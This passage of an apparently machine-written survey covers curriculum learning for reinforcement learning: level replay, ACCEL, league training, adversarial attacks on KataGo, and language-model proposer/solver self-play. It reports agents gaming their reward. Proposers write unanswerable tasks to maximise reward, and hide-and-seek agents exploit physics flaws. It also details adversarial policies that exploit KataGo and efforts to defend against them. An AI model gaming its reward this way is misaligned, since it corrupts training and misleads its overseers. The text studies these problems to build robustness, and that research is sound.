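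PLR adds little overhead because it stores a score and a timestamp for each level and needs no second agent. Any policy-gradient algorithm can use it without modification. But it can only find levels that the generator already produces, so it helps less as useful levels become rarer.

### Training only on replayed levels

In ordinary PLR, the student trains on new random levels as well as replayed ones. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* proposed a robust version, in which the student's weights change only after episodes on replayed levels. The student still plays each new random level, but only so that the teacher can score it. If the score is high enough, the level enters a store of limited size, from which the teacher picks levels to replay. The robust version also scores levels by positive value loss or maximum Monte Carlo instead of the original measure of prediction error.

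The argument for discarding half the experience is that training on random levels favours good average performance, which can make the student worse on the levels where its regret is highest. If the student doesn't train on random levels, PAIRED's equilibrium theorem also holds for robust PLR, provided that the scores measure regret.

In mazes, ten runs of each method trained for 250 million steps. Both versions of PLR beat PAIRED well before the end, even against PAIRED agents trained for three billion steps. With the same number of weight updates, robust PLR also beat ordinary PLR and domain randomisation across the test mazes. Matching the number of updates somewhat overstates robust PLR's advantage when the simulator is slow, because its scoring episodes take simulation time but produce no updates.

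The CarRacing result is more striking. After five million steps of driving, the researchers tested the agents on copies of 20 Formula One circuits, whose shapes the 12-point generator cannot reproduce. Robust PLR scored significantly higher than ordinary PLR, although it trained on half as many episodes and made half as many updates. Here both methods used the same total amount of simulation. Robust PLR's agents also tended to have better worst results than those of the other methods.

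Domain randomisation did reasonably well on these circuits and PAIRED did badly. REPAIRED, a hybrid in which the PAIRED teacher proposes levels and each agent keeps its own store of them, did much better than PAIRED but still worse than domain randomisation. In the mazes, PLR's random search also found layouts as complex as the trained teachers did, after far fewer updates. On this evidence, how levels were selected mattered more than how skilled their generator was, at least where random generation produces good levels fairly often.

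### Editing the best levels

Where good levels are rare, it makes sense to build on the ones already found. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added random edits to robust PLR and called the result ACCEL:

1. Start with very simple levels, such as empty rooms, and put the ones with high scores in a store.
2. On some episodes, draw a fresh level from the generator and run the student on it without training. Keep the level if its positive value loss is high enough.
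3. On the others, replay a stored level and train on it.
4. Make a few random changes to the level just replayed, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. Run the student on the new version without training, and keep it if its score is high enough.

ACCEL takes mutation from POET but replaces the hand-set limits with an estimate of regret, and it trains one student instead of a population. It assumes that a small edit changes regret only a little. This is plausible when the edit makes a stump slightly taller, but in a maze, one extra block can seal off the goal. Such a level gets a low score once the value function predicts failure there, so ACCEL does not store it.

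After 20,000 training updates, ACCEL's agents solved nearly all the hand-made test mazes, while PLR's solved less than 80%, averaged over the middle half of results. In random mazes of 51 × 51 cells, far larger than any training maze, ACCEL's agents succeeded 53% of the time and PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed.

The successful agents had learned, roughly, to follow the left-hand wall. This always works in mazes like these, whose walls all connect, but an agent following a detached wall could go round in circles. The 53% result therefore shows only that the agents could apply one useful rule to much larger mazes where it works, rather than that they were skilled at mazes in general. As described earlier, Rutherford and colleagues found little difference between most methods on the usual test mazes, so the size of ACCEL's lead may also depend on the implementation.

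ACCEL's advantage was larger on POET's two-legged walker. Eight numbers described each course, and each method had ten runs. ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible score over five test sets, almost three times PLR's result. The student learns nothing from many randomly generated courses. Agents trained by weaker methods often learned to stand still to avoid the penalty for falling, as also happened in POET's own comparisons.

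Parker-Holder and colleagues ran a harder test using the same five numbers as POET. They drew 1,000 new courses that met all three of POET's conditions for an extremely challenging level. ACCEL's agents finished 12% of them, compared with 2% for ALP-GMM and 1% for PLR. The researchers also tested ACCEL's agents on six settings from courses that POET had solved. Success rates were low, but nine of the ten agents finished at least one setting at least once in 100 attempts. This comparison is unfair to ACCEL because its agents faced a new course on every attempt, whereas POET had needed to solve only one fixed course for each setting.

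Both results measure single policies, which POET's list of solved levels did not. They also show that ACCEL's agents are far from robust, since they fail 88% of attempts on the hardest courses. Parker-Holder and colleagues point out that the share of extremely challenging courses in ACCEL's store grew throughout training. But a course enters the store by having a high score, which does not require the agent to finish it reliably.

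ACCEL uses far less computation than POET. An ACCEL run fits on one graphics card and takes about two billion steps in the simulator, which the paper puts at less than 0.5% of POET's total in one place and less than 0.05% in another. However, POET produces a population of specialists, and some of them may solve courses that no ACCEL agent can.

ACCEL adds edits to PLR, which improved results in both the maze and walker environments. It also starts from the simplest levels, which mattered more for the walker than in mazes. Starting this way is not always possible, because the levels that are simplest to describe may not be the easiest to play. In hide-and-seek, for example, an empty room gives the hider nowhere to hide.

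ACCEL judges each stored level separately, whereas Liu and Chen use the history of edits to build the graph of environments described earlier.

### Designing tasks and levels together

All of these methods vary the level but keep the same task, such as reaching the goal. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2026) introduces ATLAS, which varies both. ATLAS gives the student a grid of rooms and an instruction such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". It represents the instruction as a reward machine, a small diagram of stages in which specified events move the student from one stage to another. The student gets a reward of 1 on reaching the last stage and nothing before that. A separate part of the policy network processes the diagram, so one policy can follow many instructions.

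When a program drew the instruction and the grid independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. For example, the instruction might require a red door in a grid without one. ATLAS applies robust PLR or ACCEL to the pairs so that the store fills with ones that are solvable but still hard. The ACCEL version can edit the grid or the instruction. It can also reuse a half-finished episode, either by making the stage the agent reached the new final stage or by starting a new problem from that point.

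Domain randomisation solved almost none of the test problems. Both regret-based versions did far better, and nearly all the pairs in their stores eventually became solvable. They had similar average success rates, but ACCEL did better on the hardest problems, as measured by CVaR. They also scored about the same on 150 hand-made problems, some of which punish short-sighted behaviour. In one, the agent makes the task impossible if it unlocks the wrong door.

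In the most useful experiment for a builder, Furelos-Blanco and colleagues changed the generator so that each instruction used only objects present in its grid, which made 83.4% of the pairs of instruction and grid solvable. Domain randomisation then caught up with robust PLR and ACCEL. Agents trained with each of the three methods solved about 91.6% of the hand-made problems, although the results for robust PLR and ACCEL had risen by only 1 to 3%.

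So the curriculum's advantage in this setting came almost entirely from avoiding impossible problems. A quick first step would be to estimate what share of random levels is solvable and, if it is low, to fix the generator before building a teacher. Fixing the generator isn't always feasible, because a key may lie behind the door it opens, and checking for such cases can be as hard as solving the level. ATLAS performs nearly as well without a better generator, which helps where nobody can write one.

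Performance also depended on how many changes ACCEL made to a problem at once, which was between 7 and 10 by default. Performance fell by about 40% with a single change and by about 15% with three, while 20 changes made almost no difference. Small steps evidently explored too slowly here, although they are the natural choice if regret varies smoothly. Editing only the grid or only the instruction also did significantly worse than editing both. Harder instructions remained a problem for the method as a whole. Success on the hand-made problems dropped by about 35% when the diagrams could branch into alternative routes.

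### Training a teacher once for many students

A trained teacher may still be worthwhile if it can teach more than one student. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, consider a case where each student can train in only 50 environments. Their teacher, SHED, observes the student's scores on 10 or 15 fixed evaluation levels and picks the settings of the next environment. After the student has trained there, the teacher's reward is

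Σᵢ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) − η · cv,

where pᵢ and pᵢ′ are the scores on evaluation level i before and after. The term cv is the standard deviation of the changes divided by their mean, and η sets its weight. SHED therefore rewards learning progress across a representative set of levels and penalises uneven progress. Regret plays no part in it. One risk is that cv grows without limit as the average change approaches zero, so late in training the penalty could swamp the rest of the reward.

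Each step of the teacher's experience requires a full round of student training, so Li and colleagues supplement the real examples with generated ones. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network often used to generate images, to predict how a student's scores will change after training in a given environment. The teacher then learns from both kinds of example. After 50 students, SHED's latest student did better than those trained with PAIRED, ACCEL or domain randomisation on unfamiliar test levels in a lunar-landing game, on the walker's courses and in mazes. The same teacher did less well without the generated examples.

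The comparison favours methods that work quickly, because each student received only 1,000 updates. ACCEL's original walker experiments used 30,000, so ACCEL had little time here to build up complexity. SHED also learned from about 2,500 environments before it could teach well. If another method needed 300 environments to bring a student to the same standard, SHED would use 250 fewer for each new student and make up for the initial 2,500 after ten students. For a single student, it would use more environments in total. Li and colleagues suggest training the teacher in simulation and then using it on real robots, but that would work only if real robots learn in much the same way as simulated ones, which the researchers have not tested. They also expect SHED to lose its advantage when a level has many parameters, a difficulty that PAIRED's teacher also faces in mazes.

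## Using opponents as the curriculum

In a two-player game, the opponent is part of the training task, so a stronger opponent makes the task harder. In self-play, the agent plays against a copy of itself, so the opponent improves whenever the agent does. If the game is symmetric and has no draws, each copy wins half the time. This keeps the success rate near 0.5, where learnability is highest, without anyone designing or scoring levels.

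A beginner and a champion would each win half their games against a copy of themselves, so the win rate in self-play does not show whether the agent is improving. The agent may even be cycling through the same strategies.

### Why self-play can cycle

Suppose agents play rock-paper-scissors, and each new agent learns the best reply to only the previous one. If the first agent always plays rock, the second learns to play paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again. Each agent beats the one before it in every game, yet the fourth is no better than the first. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) uses this example to explain how an agent can keep improving against its current self while forgetting how to beat earlier versions.

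A player who chooses each move a third of the time avoids this. Against rock, that player averages ⅓ × 0 + ⅓ × 1 + ⅓ × (−1) = 0, and the average against paper or scissors is also 0. A policy's exploitability is how much the best possible opponent gains against it, beyond what perfect play on both sides would give. It is 0 for the player who mixes moves equally and 1 for someone who always plays rock. For someone who plays rock 40% of the time and the other moves 30% each, it is 0.1, because an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of games and loses 30%.

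Fictitious play is meant to reach such a mixture by keeping every past policy and training each new one against the whole collection. If it starts with rock and changes move whenever two replies are equally good, the collection contains 49 rocks, 50 papers and 51 scissors after 150 rounds. An opponent who knew these proportions could gain only 1/150 per game. But the latest agent plays a single move and loses every game to an opponent who knows which one. The theory of fictitious play applies to the mixture, so a builder who keeps only the final network can't rely on it.

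### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained simulated teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers by self-play. At each step, the hiders receive a reward of 1 if all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward. An episode lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40%. The arena contains walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents can move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place, but they receive no reward for doing so.

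The teams went through six stages:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million episodes, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters.
4. About 10 million episodes later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. After 380 million episodes in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp onto a loose box and rode the box to the shelter.
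6. Hiders locked all the boxes before building.

Each new strategy gave the other team a new problem to solve, so the opponents acted as a curriculum. The progression appeared in three separate runs, but training failed when each update used a quarter of the usual experience, and fewer stages appeared when the arenas varied less. Agents could ride boxes only because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding. Baker and colleagues list other cases where agents exploited flaws in the physics.

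Baker and colleagues also fine-tuned the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same kind of arena. On three tasks, these agents did somewhat better than agents trained from scratch or agents rewarded for exploring, but on the other two they did not. One of those two was building a shelter around an object, which they learned slightly more slowly than agents trained from scratch, even though hiders routinely build shelters. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily. These experiments measure how quickly agents learn new tasks, so they give little evidence about how a team that has finished training would cope with an unfamiliar opponent.

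### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight with only partial knowledge of what the opponent is doing. Like rock-paper-scissors, it has strategies that beat each other in cycles. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues addressed this in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* with a league, which is a growing collection of agents and frozen copies of their earlier versions. All the agents first learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games.

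The league trained twelve agents at once:

- Three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, learned to beat everyone. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past members of the league. The other 15% went to old opponents they could no longer beat and to past exploiters.
- Three main exploiters looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. An exploiter that beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games joined the league as a frozen opponent, and then started again from the imitation policy.
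- Six league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league.

Many past opponents soon become too easy, so the league more often selects those the agent still struggles to beat. If p is the agent's chance of beating an opponent, the main agents normally face that opponent with probability proportional to (1 − p)ᵏ, where a larger k favours hard opponents more strongly. With k = 1 and three opponents that the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, 60% of games are against the hardest. Main exploiters and struggling main agents instead use p(1 − p), the learnability score. With the same three opponents, 58% of games would be against the evenly matched one.

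Training took 44 days and created almost 900 players. The final agents played anonymously on the game's official server and ranked above 99.8% of active human players, while agents that had only imitated humans ranked above 84%. In smaller experiments, main agents reached a rating of 1,540 when trained without exploiters and 1,824 when trained with both kinds. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated agents would win about 84% of games against the lower-rated ones.

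The main agents also seemed to grow more robust during training. Exploiters had less success against them, and they did better against held-out opponents that followed particular human strategies. But Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the online games did not directly measure whether someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player quoted by DeepMind, could still spot some of its weaknesses.

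A league is not always necessary for strong play. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained by plain self-play stayed at the top of a strategy game's public ranking for two months. But a ranking depends on which opponents happen to play, and few of them will have practised against the agent.

### The attack on KataGo

A stricter test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new opponent solely to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues (a different Wang from the one who led the work on POET) did this to KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play, and it searches ahead before each move, examining a number of positions called visits. Wang and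 colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

The attacker could only make legal moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but could not see the network's weights. The attacker started from random weights and learned by playing frozen versions of KataGo. Since a beginner would lose every game to the full program, Wang and colleagues used a curriculum, moving the attacker on to later versions of KataGo and then giving KataGo more search as the attacker's win rate rose.

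The first attacker exploited a scoring rule by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a second attacker against the patched program.

The new attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo usually predicts victory with more than 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when the patched program played without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it searched with 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched program at the same setting, the attacker won 97.3%. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still won 72% of 50 games.

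Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and the attacker loses to human amateurs. Amateurs beat the attacker, which beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. This is a cycle like the one in rock-paper-scissors, and many researchers expected such cycles to fade in Go as players became stronger.

The attacker rarely beat other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, partly because it was still predicting KataGo's replies. Its strategy transferred much better, including to human players. A Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the strategy to beat four other leading programs.

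For comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The newspaper reports that Shin won the second game by simplifying the board early and playing a precise endgame. The versions and time limits differ, so the comparison is loose, but Shin needed a head start in ordinary play, while someone who knew the trick could give KataGo a head start and still win.

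### Attempts to repair it

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved program, and it began winning again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they trained the defender and attacker in turn for nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, and then the attacker trained against the new defender. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate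 distant points directly.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before the defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | Last of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Defender after nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
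| Defender after nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

All the attackers in the table capture rings. Humans see only minor differences between the variations and find them about equally easy to stop, but a defender that had learned to handle some of them still lost to others. The new attacker in the nine-round experiment started from an early version that did not use rings, yet it learned to capture them with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues also found that KataGo can be made to give away two stones needlessly. An attacker exploiting this weakness won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, although it did less well against deeper search.

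The defences did increase the computation needed for attacks, and most attackers became less effective as the defender searched more. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the attacker that won 65% of games against the December 2023 version won 27% when the defender used 65,536 visits. Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computation to be practical. But in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, which limits how many a defender can train on. Faster search methods may help, such as MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes. It looks for situations where an agent fails, and doesn't require training an attacker.

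The nine-round results also show that a failed attack can make a defender look more robust than it is. The new attacker stopped improving at a 4% win rate against the defender at 4,096 visits, but the last attacker in the series won 42% of games against the same defender when the defender searched sixteen times as much. A policy is at least as exploitable as an attacker's win rate shows, but a low win rate may only mean that the attacker was poor.

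### How far the Go result generalises

The attack on KataGo shows that an agent can become superhuman by playing ever stronger opponents and still be beaten with little compute. It does not show that every agent trained against opponents has such a weakness. How far the result extends depends on why KataGo fails.

The convolutional network is at most part of the explanation, since the vision transformer failed too. Architecture still seems to matter, though. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined the two designs and reduced the attack's success on 24 recorded games from 70% to 24%.

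Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that faces only its own style of play may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. But the networks that Ju and colleagues tested on these games had learned from a million games between strong humans, without self-play, and the convolutional one was still vulnerable. Both results could arise because large rings seldom matter in games between strong players, human or machine, so neither source of data trains a network to judge them. Sukhbaatar and colleagues identified the same limit in asymmetric self-play, where Bob reliably learns only the tasks that Alice sets.

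The cycle is also not inherent to Go, because both players see the whole board and nothing is random, so in principle some fixed strategy guarantees the best possible result against everyone. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, any predictable player can be beaten. KataGo's training did not reach Go's ideal strategy, and finding it may take more computation than is realistic. However, mistakes may matter unusually much in Go, since losing one large group can decide the game. A similar mistake in a task with many small rewards might barely reduce the total reward.

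KataGo's ordinary training had no exploiters, so the original attack provides little evidence about leagues. The nine-round defence was closer to a league, but its attackers all descended from a single ancestor, while AlphaStar's league contained almost 900 players. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested leagues more directly by training fresh exploiters against frozen policies in a two-player fighting game. Most policies from a league, and from a related method called PSRO that keeps adding best replies to a population, were less exploitable than a policy trained without a learning opponent. Even so, the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one of them. *GPT-Red* (2026) found a similar benefit in language models, which resisted held-out attacks better after training against attackers that kept learning than after training against frozen ones.

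*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in small poker games and several other environments by letting an attacker remove some of their legal moves. The agents did badly and did not recover with further training. This suggests that fragility is not confined to Go. However, ordinary opponents cannot remove a player's moves, so the result is weaker evidence that other self-play agents would lose to an attacker that follows the rules and takes little compute to train.

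All the Go attacks also rely on the victim's policy staying fixed. A human who lost a ring of stones this way would probably watch for it in the next game, whereas a fixed policy can lose to the same attack indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest defences that update the program while it is in use. That could protect it from repeated attacks, but it would not prevent the first loss, which is the one that matters when a single failure does serious harm.

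## Letting language models write the tasks

In the curricula described so far, a person decided in advance what could vary, such as the walls of a maze or the height of a stump. A language model can write a task as code or text, so it can also change the rules of a game or invent a new kind of puzzle. Researchers use language models either to write training environments for a separate reinforcement learning agent or to set problems for another language model, often a copy of the first.

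### Environments written as code

Much of the work on coded environments starts from OMNI-EPIC (2025), which has a language model program environments that are new, interesting by human standards and learnable. Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026), in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, point out that OMNI-EPIC treats these environments as separate challenges, while a student that is stuck in a complicated game needs a sequence that builds up to the hard parts. Their method, DiCode, produces such a sequence for the survival game Craftax:

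1. The teacher picks a stored program on which the student succeeds at least half the time, provided that the student still succeeds less than a quarter of the time on every program already derived from it. Programs with higher learnability are more likely choices.
2. A language model reads a description of that program and the student's success rates, both there and in the full game. It then describes a new training world.
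3. The language model turns the description into Python code, which sets the starting world, some of the rules and the goal.
4. The student plays briefly in the new world, and the teacher discards any program that crashes.
5. The student spends 20% of its training on the full game and the rest on new and stored programs. Prioritised level replay picks the stored ones, using learnability as the score.

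Each program lays out a different world in every episode, so it is strictly a small distribution of levels and not a single level.

In one case, the student was doing well in a world where it had to make iron armour with workstations and materials nearby. The language model then removed these aids and added to the goal.

Reaching a program's goal earns the student a bonus of at least twice its average return in the full game. Without the bonus, the student collected easy rewards such as food and ignored the goal. The teacher then could not distinguish a world that was too hard from one where the student had not attempted the goal.

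After two billion training steps, Mitsides and colleagues tested the students on 1,024 new Craftax worlds. DiCode's average return over eight runs was 48.55, 17% above the 41.59 of the best alternative, ordinary training on the full game with no curriculum. Domain randomisation, prioritised level replay and Sampling for Learnability did no better than ordinary training, but they could choose only the terrain, whereas DiCode could also change the rules and starting equipment.

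DiCode's students defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes and a gnome archer in 11%, while students trained by the other methods never defeated either. DiCode's students made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best alternative.

Mitsides and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. When the language model could set only the goal, the return fell to 42.82. When it received no information about the student or the parent program, the return was 41.12, no better than ordinary training. Picking parent programs at random lowered the average return only to 46.44, but success against both gnomes fell below 1%, so the average return alone does not show most of the damage.

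The tests used new worlds, so they are evidence of generalisation within Craftax, but an agent that beats the gnome warrior in 15% of episodes is far from reliable.

### Coded policies against coded environments

Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, have a language model write the agent as well as its environments. Their policies are Python programs, so no neural network learns from reward during the run. GPT-5.2 writes both sides of a two-player game:

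1. The language model writes several variants of the current policy, and the system keeps the one that succeeds most often in the newest environment.
2. The system runs every stored policy in every stored environment, for 100 episodes each.
3. From these success rates, it calculates how often to use each policy so that the lowest success rate in any stored environment is as high as possible.
4. The language model writes several variants of the latest environment, and the system keeps the one where this mixture of policies does worst.

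If mᵢⱼ is the success rate of policy i in environment j, step 3 chooses weights wᵢ, which add up to 1, to maximise

min over j of Σᵢ wᵢmᵢⱼ.

Suppose one policy always succeeds in environment A but only 20% of the time in environment B, and another policy does the reverse. Each policy alone has a 20% success rate in its worse environment. Choosing between them by a coin toss before each episode gives a 60% success rate in both environments.

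This is an equilibrium of the game between the stored policies and the stored environments. It covers nothing outside that collection, and step 4 searches for a new environment where the mixture does badly. Even within the collection, the 60% is an average over coin tosses, so in any one episode the agent may be running the policy that succeeds only 20% of the time in that environment.

Like the worst-case teachers described earlier, step 4 rewards only a low success rate, so it could easily produce impossible environments. COvolve avoids this by checking environments with code that the language model may not change. In the mazes, for example, the code searches for a route to the goal.

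The test domains were mazes with keys and doors, two-dimensional navigation around obstacles, and driving in the CARLA simulator. The language model failed in all three domains when it tried to write a policy directly for the hardest environment, so the intermediate steps mattered.

The evidence for the equilibrium itself is weaker. On three standard mazes that COvolve had not generated, the mixture succeeded every time, but so did the latest single policy. Sygkounas and colleagues note that these mazes are much simpler than the generated ones. In a new CARLA town, the mixture succeeded in 71% of episodes and the latest policy in 62%, but each figure comes from only two runs of the whole procedure. The mixture did preserve success on old environments that the latest policy could no longer handle, which was its main purpose.

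### Proposers and solvers

When one language model sets problems for another, the teacher is usually called the proposer and the student the solver. In asymmetric self-play, the teacher, Alice, proved that a task was possible by doing it first. A proposer, however, can write a maths problem that it cannot solve, so the right answer has to come from somewhere else. Absolute Zero and R-Zero, both from 2025, differ mainly in where that answer comes from.

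Absolute Zero trains one model in both roles on tasks about short Python programs. *CompassPlay* (2026), which reruns the method, describes it roughly as follows:

1. As proposer, the model reads some past tasks and writes a new one based on a program. The task may ask for the program's output, for an input that produces a given output, or for the program itself.
2. As solver, the model attempts the task several times. A Python interpreter checks each attempt, and the solver earns a reward for each correct one.
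3. If a fraction p of the attempts succeed, the proposer earns 1 − p, provided that p is neither 0 nor 1.

The proposer therefore receives a reward of 0.875 for a task solved once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one solved seven times in eight. Learnability would give both tasks the same score.

R-Zero has no interpreter. It trains two copies of a model in turn on maths questions, as Selvendran and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, explain:

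1. The proposer writes questions, and a frozen copy of the solver answers each one several times (ten in their experiments).
2. The most common answer becomes the reference answer. The fraction of attempts that agree with it is p̂.
3. The proposer earns the smaller of p̂ and 1 − p̂, minus a penalty for wording that is too similar to other questions in the batch.
4. The proposer is then frozen, and the solver trains on a filtered set of its questions. The solver earns a reward whenever it gives the reference answer.

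Absolute Zero counts an attempt as correct if running the code confirms it, while R-Zero checks whether the attempt matches the solver's most frequent earlier answer to the same question.

### How a badly posed problem earns the most

A common reward for the proposer is

1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

where p is the solver's success rate. It is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 at either extreme. R-Zero's reward is half of this, with agreement in place of success.

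Suppose the proposer writes "Ana and Ben ran a race. Who won?" and records Ana as the answer. The problem gives no way to tell who won, so the solver guesses. It is right half the time, and the proposer receives a reward of 1. A sound problem that the solver gets right 80% of the time yields a reward of only 0.4. The proposer learns to write more unanswerable questions, and the solver learns nothing useful from them.

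Measuring p from ten attempts doesn't fix this. Ten guesses seldom split exactly five to five, so the race question's average reward is about 0.75, which is still nearly twice the reward for the sound problem.

Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Self-Play*, warn that proposers often exploit this reward by writing ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. Their remedy is to pay the proposer only for tasks that pass a validity filter:

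- The task has the required format.
- It passes checks written for that kind of task.
- One answer is the most common among the solver's attempts, and it matches the proposer's recorded answer.

The last check alone would catch some of the race questions. With ten guesses between two names, Ana gets a clear majority 38% of the time. If tasks that fail the check earn no reward, the race question's average reward falls to about 0.25, while the sound problem still earns about 0.37. The sound problem now earns more, as it should, but more than a third of the bad questions still pass. The check also discards sound problems on which the solver usually makes the same mistake, and those may be the ones it most needs.

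Huang and colleagues combine this filter with "skills", reusable packages of instructions, examples and checking code that guide the proposer. They tested the method on five models for five rounds each. On two benchmarks that test whether models call software tools correctly, one 4-billion-parameter model's score rose from 60.2% to 66.7%. With ordinary self-play, which only filters tasks after the proposer has written them, its score reached 64.1%.

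The difference was much larger for a model that could not write valid tasks unaided. Its score rose from 20.7% to 63.6% with skills, but only to 20.8% without them. Much of that gain probably came from learning the required output format, which the untrained model often got wrong.

A stricter filter uses an outside program to work out the answer. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026; not the Jiang behind prioritised level replay) applies this to planning problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. In its method, OPT-Zero, the proposer writes a problem in words, a mathematical version of it and code to solve it. An optimisation program then tries to solve the mathematical version, and the proposer gets no reward unless that version has a finite best solution.

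This rules out problems with no answer, but the program solves the mathematics without checking that it matches the text. If the text has "at least 40 hours" and the mathematics has "at most 40 hours", the reference answer is for a different problem, and a solver that reads the text correctly will be marked wrong. OPT-Zero discards problems that the solver never gets right, which should catch many such mismatches. But the proposer and solver share the same weights, so the solver may sometimes make the same mistake, which keeps the problem in the training set and means the mistake is rewarded.

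In the logs, a badly posed problem looks like the maze with the random door because its success rate stays near 0.5. A builder can give the highest-scoring problems to people or a stronger model. If their answers disagree too, the problems are probably at fault. Recording the share of proposals that each check rejects also helps, because a rise suggests that the proposer is proposing more invalid tasks.

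### Wrong answers that win the vote

Majority voting creates a different problem, even when every question is sound. Suppose the solver gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%. The wrong answer will usually win the vote, and training will then reward it. The solver gives that answer more consistently, so p̂ rises, and a builder watching only p̂ would think the solver was improving.

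R-Zero's reward makes this more likely because it favours questions that split the solver's answers, and the majority answer is least reliable on those questions. Selvendran and Zhang cite the original R-Zero results, in which the accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. The model's performance also declined after the third round.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, found a similar levelling-off with another method that trains a model on answers it has labelled itself. A 7-billion-parameter maths model's score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round, but further rounds raised it only slightly or lowered it. The researchers suspect that errors in the labels had built up.

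Selvendran and Zhang propose using three solvers: one model at two settings of randomness, and a second model from a different family. The proposer gets an extra reward when the solvers' most common answers differ. The idea is that the two models may disagree on a question even when one of them is confidently wrong.

After one further round of training, scores on three sets of competition problems averaged 1.34 points higher than R-Zero's, but the score on easier school problems was 0.60 points lower. One round is too short to show whether the method prevents a decline that appeared after three rounds. Disagreement is also a poor sign of quality when a problem has no answer. Three solvers guessing between Ana and Ben would disagree three-quarters of the time, so the proposer would usually get the extra reward for the race question.

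A builder needs answers from outside the loop to detect wrong majorities, and the warning sign is that agreement rises while accuracy falls. Checking 200 problems from each round by hand or with exact software would measure accuracy to within about 3 percentage points (one standard error), which is enough to notice a fall like R-Zero's.

### When the problems become alike

A proposer can also keep p near its target by writing small variations of the same problem. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (Mishra, 2026) measured this by sorting maths problems into 128 groups by similarity of meaning. The model's questions fell into 89 of the groups before R-Zero training and 65 after it. The share of questions in the ten largest groups rose from 61.2% to 79.5%.

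Almost all the questions in the largest group were to find the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another. R-Zero's repetition penalty did not prevent this because it compares only the wording of questions within one batch, so it can miss reworded repeats and cannot detect repeats from earlier batches.

Mishra changed the reward to

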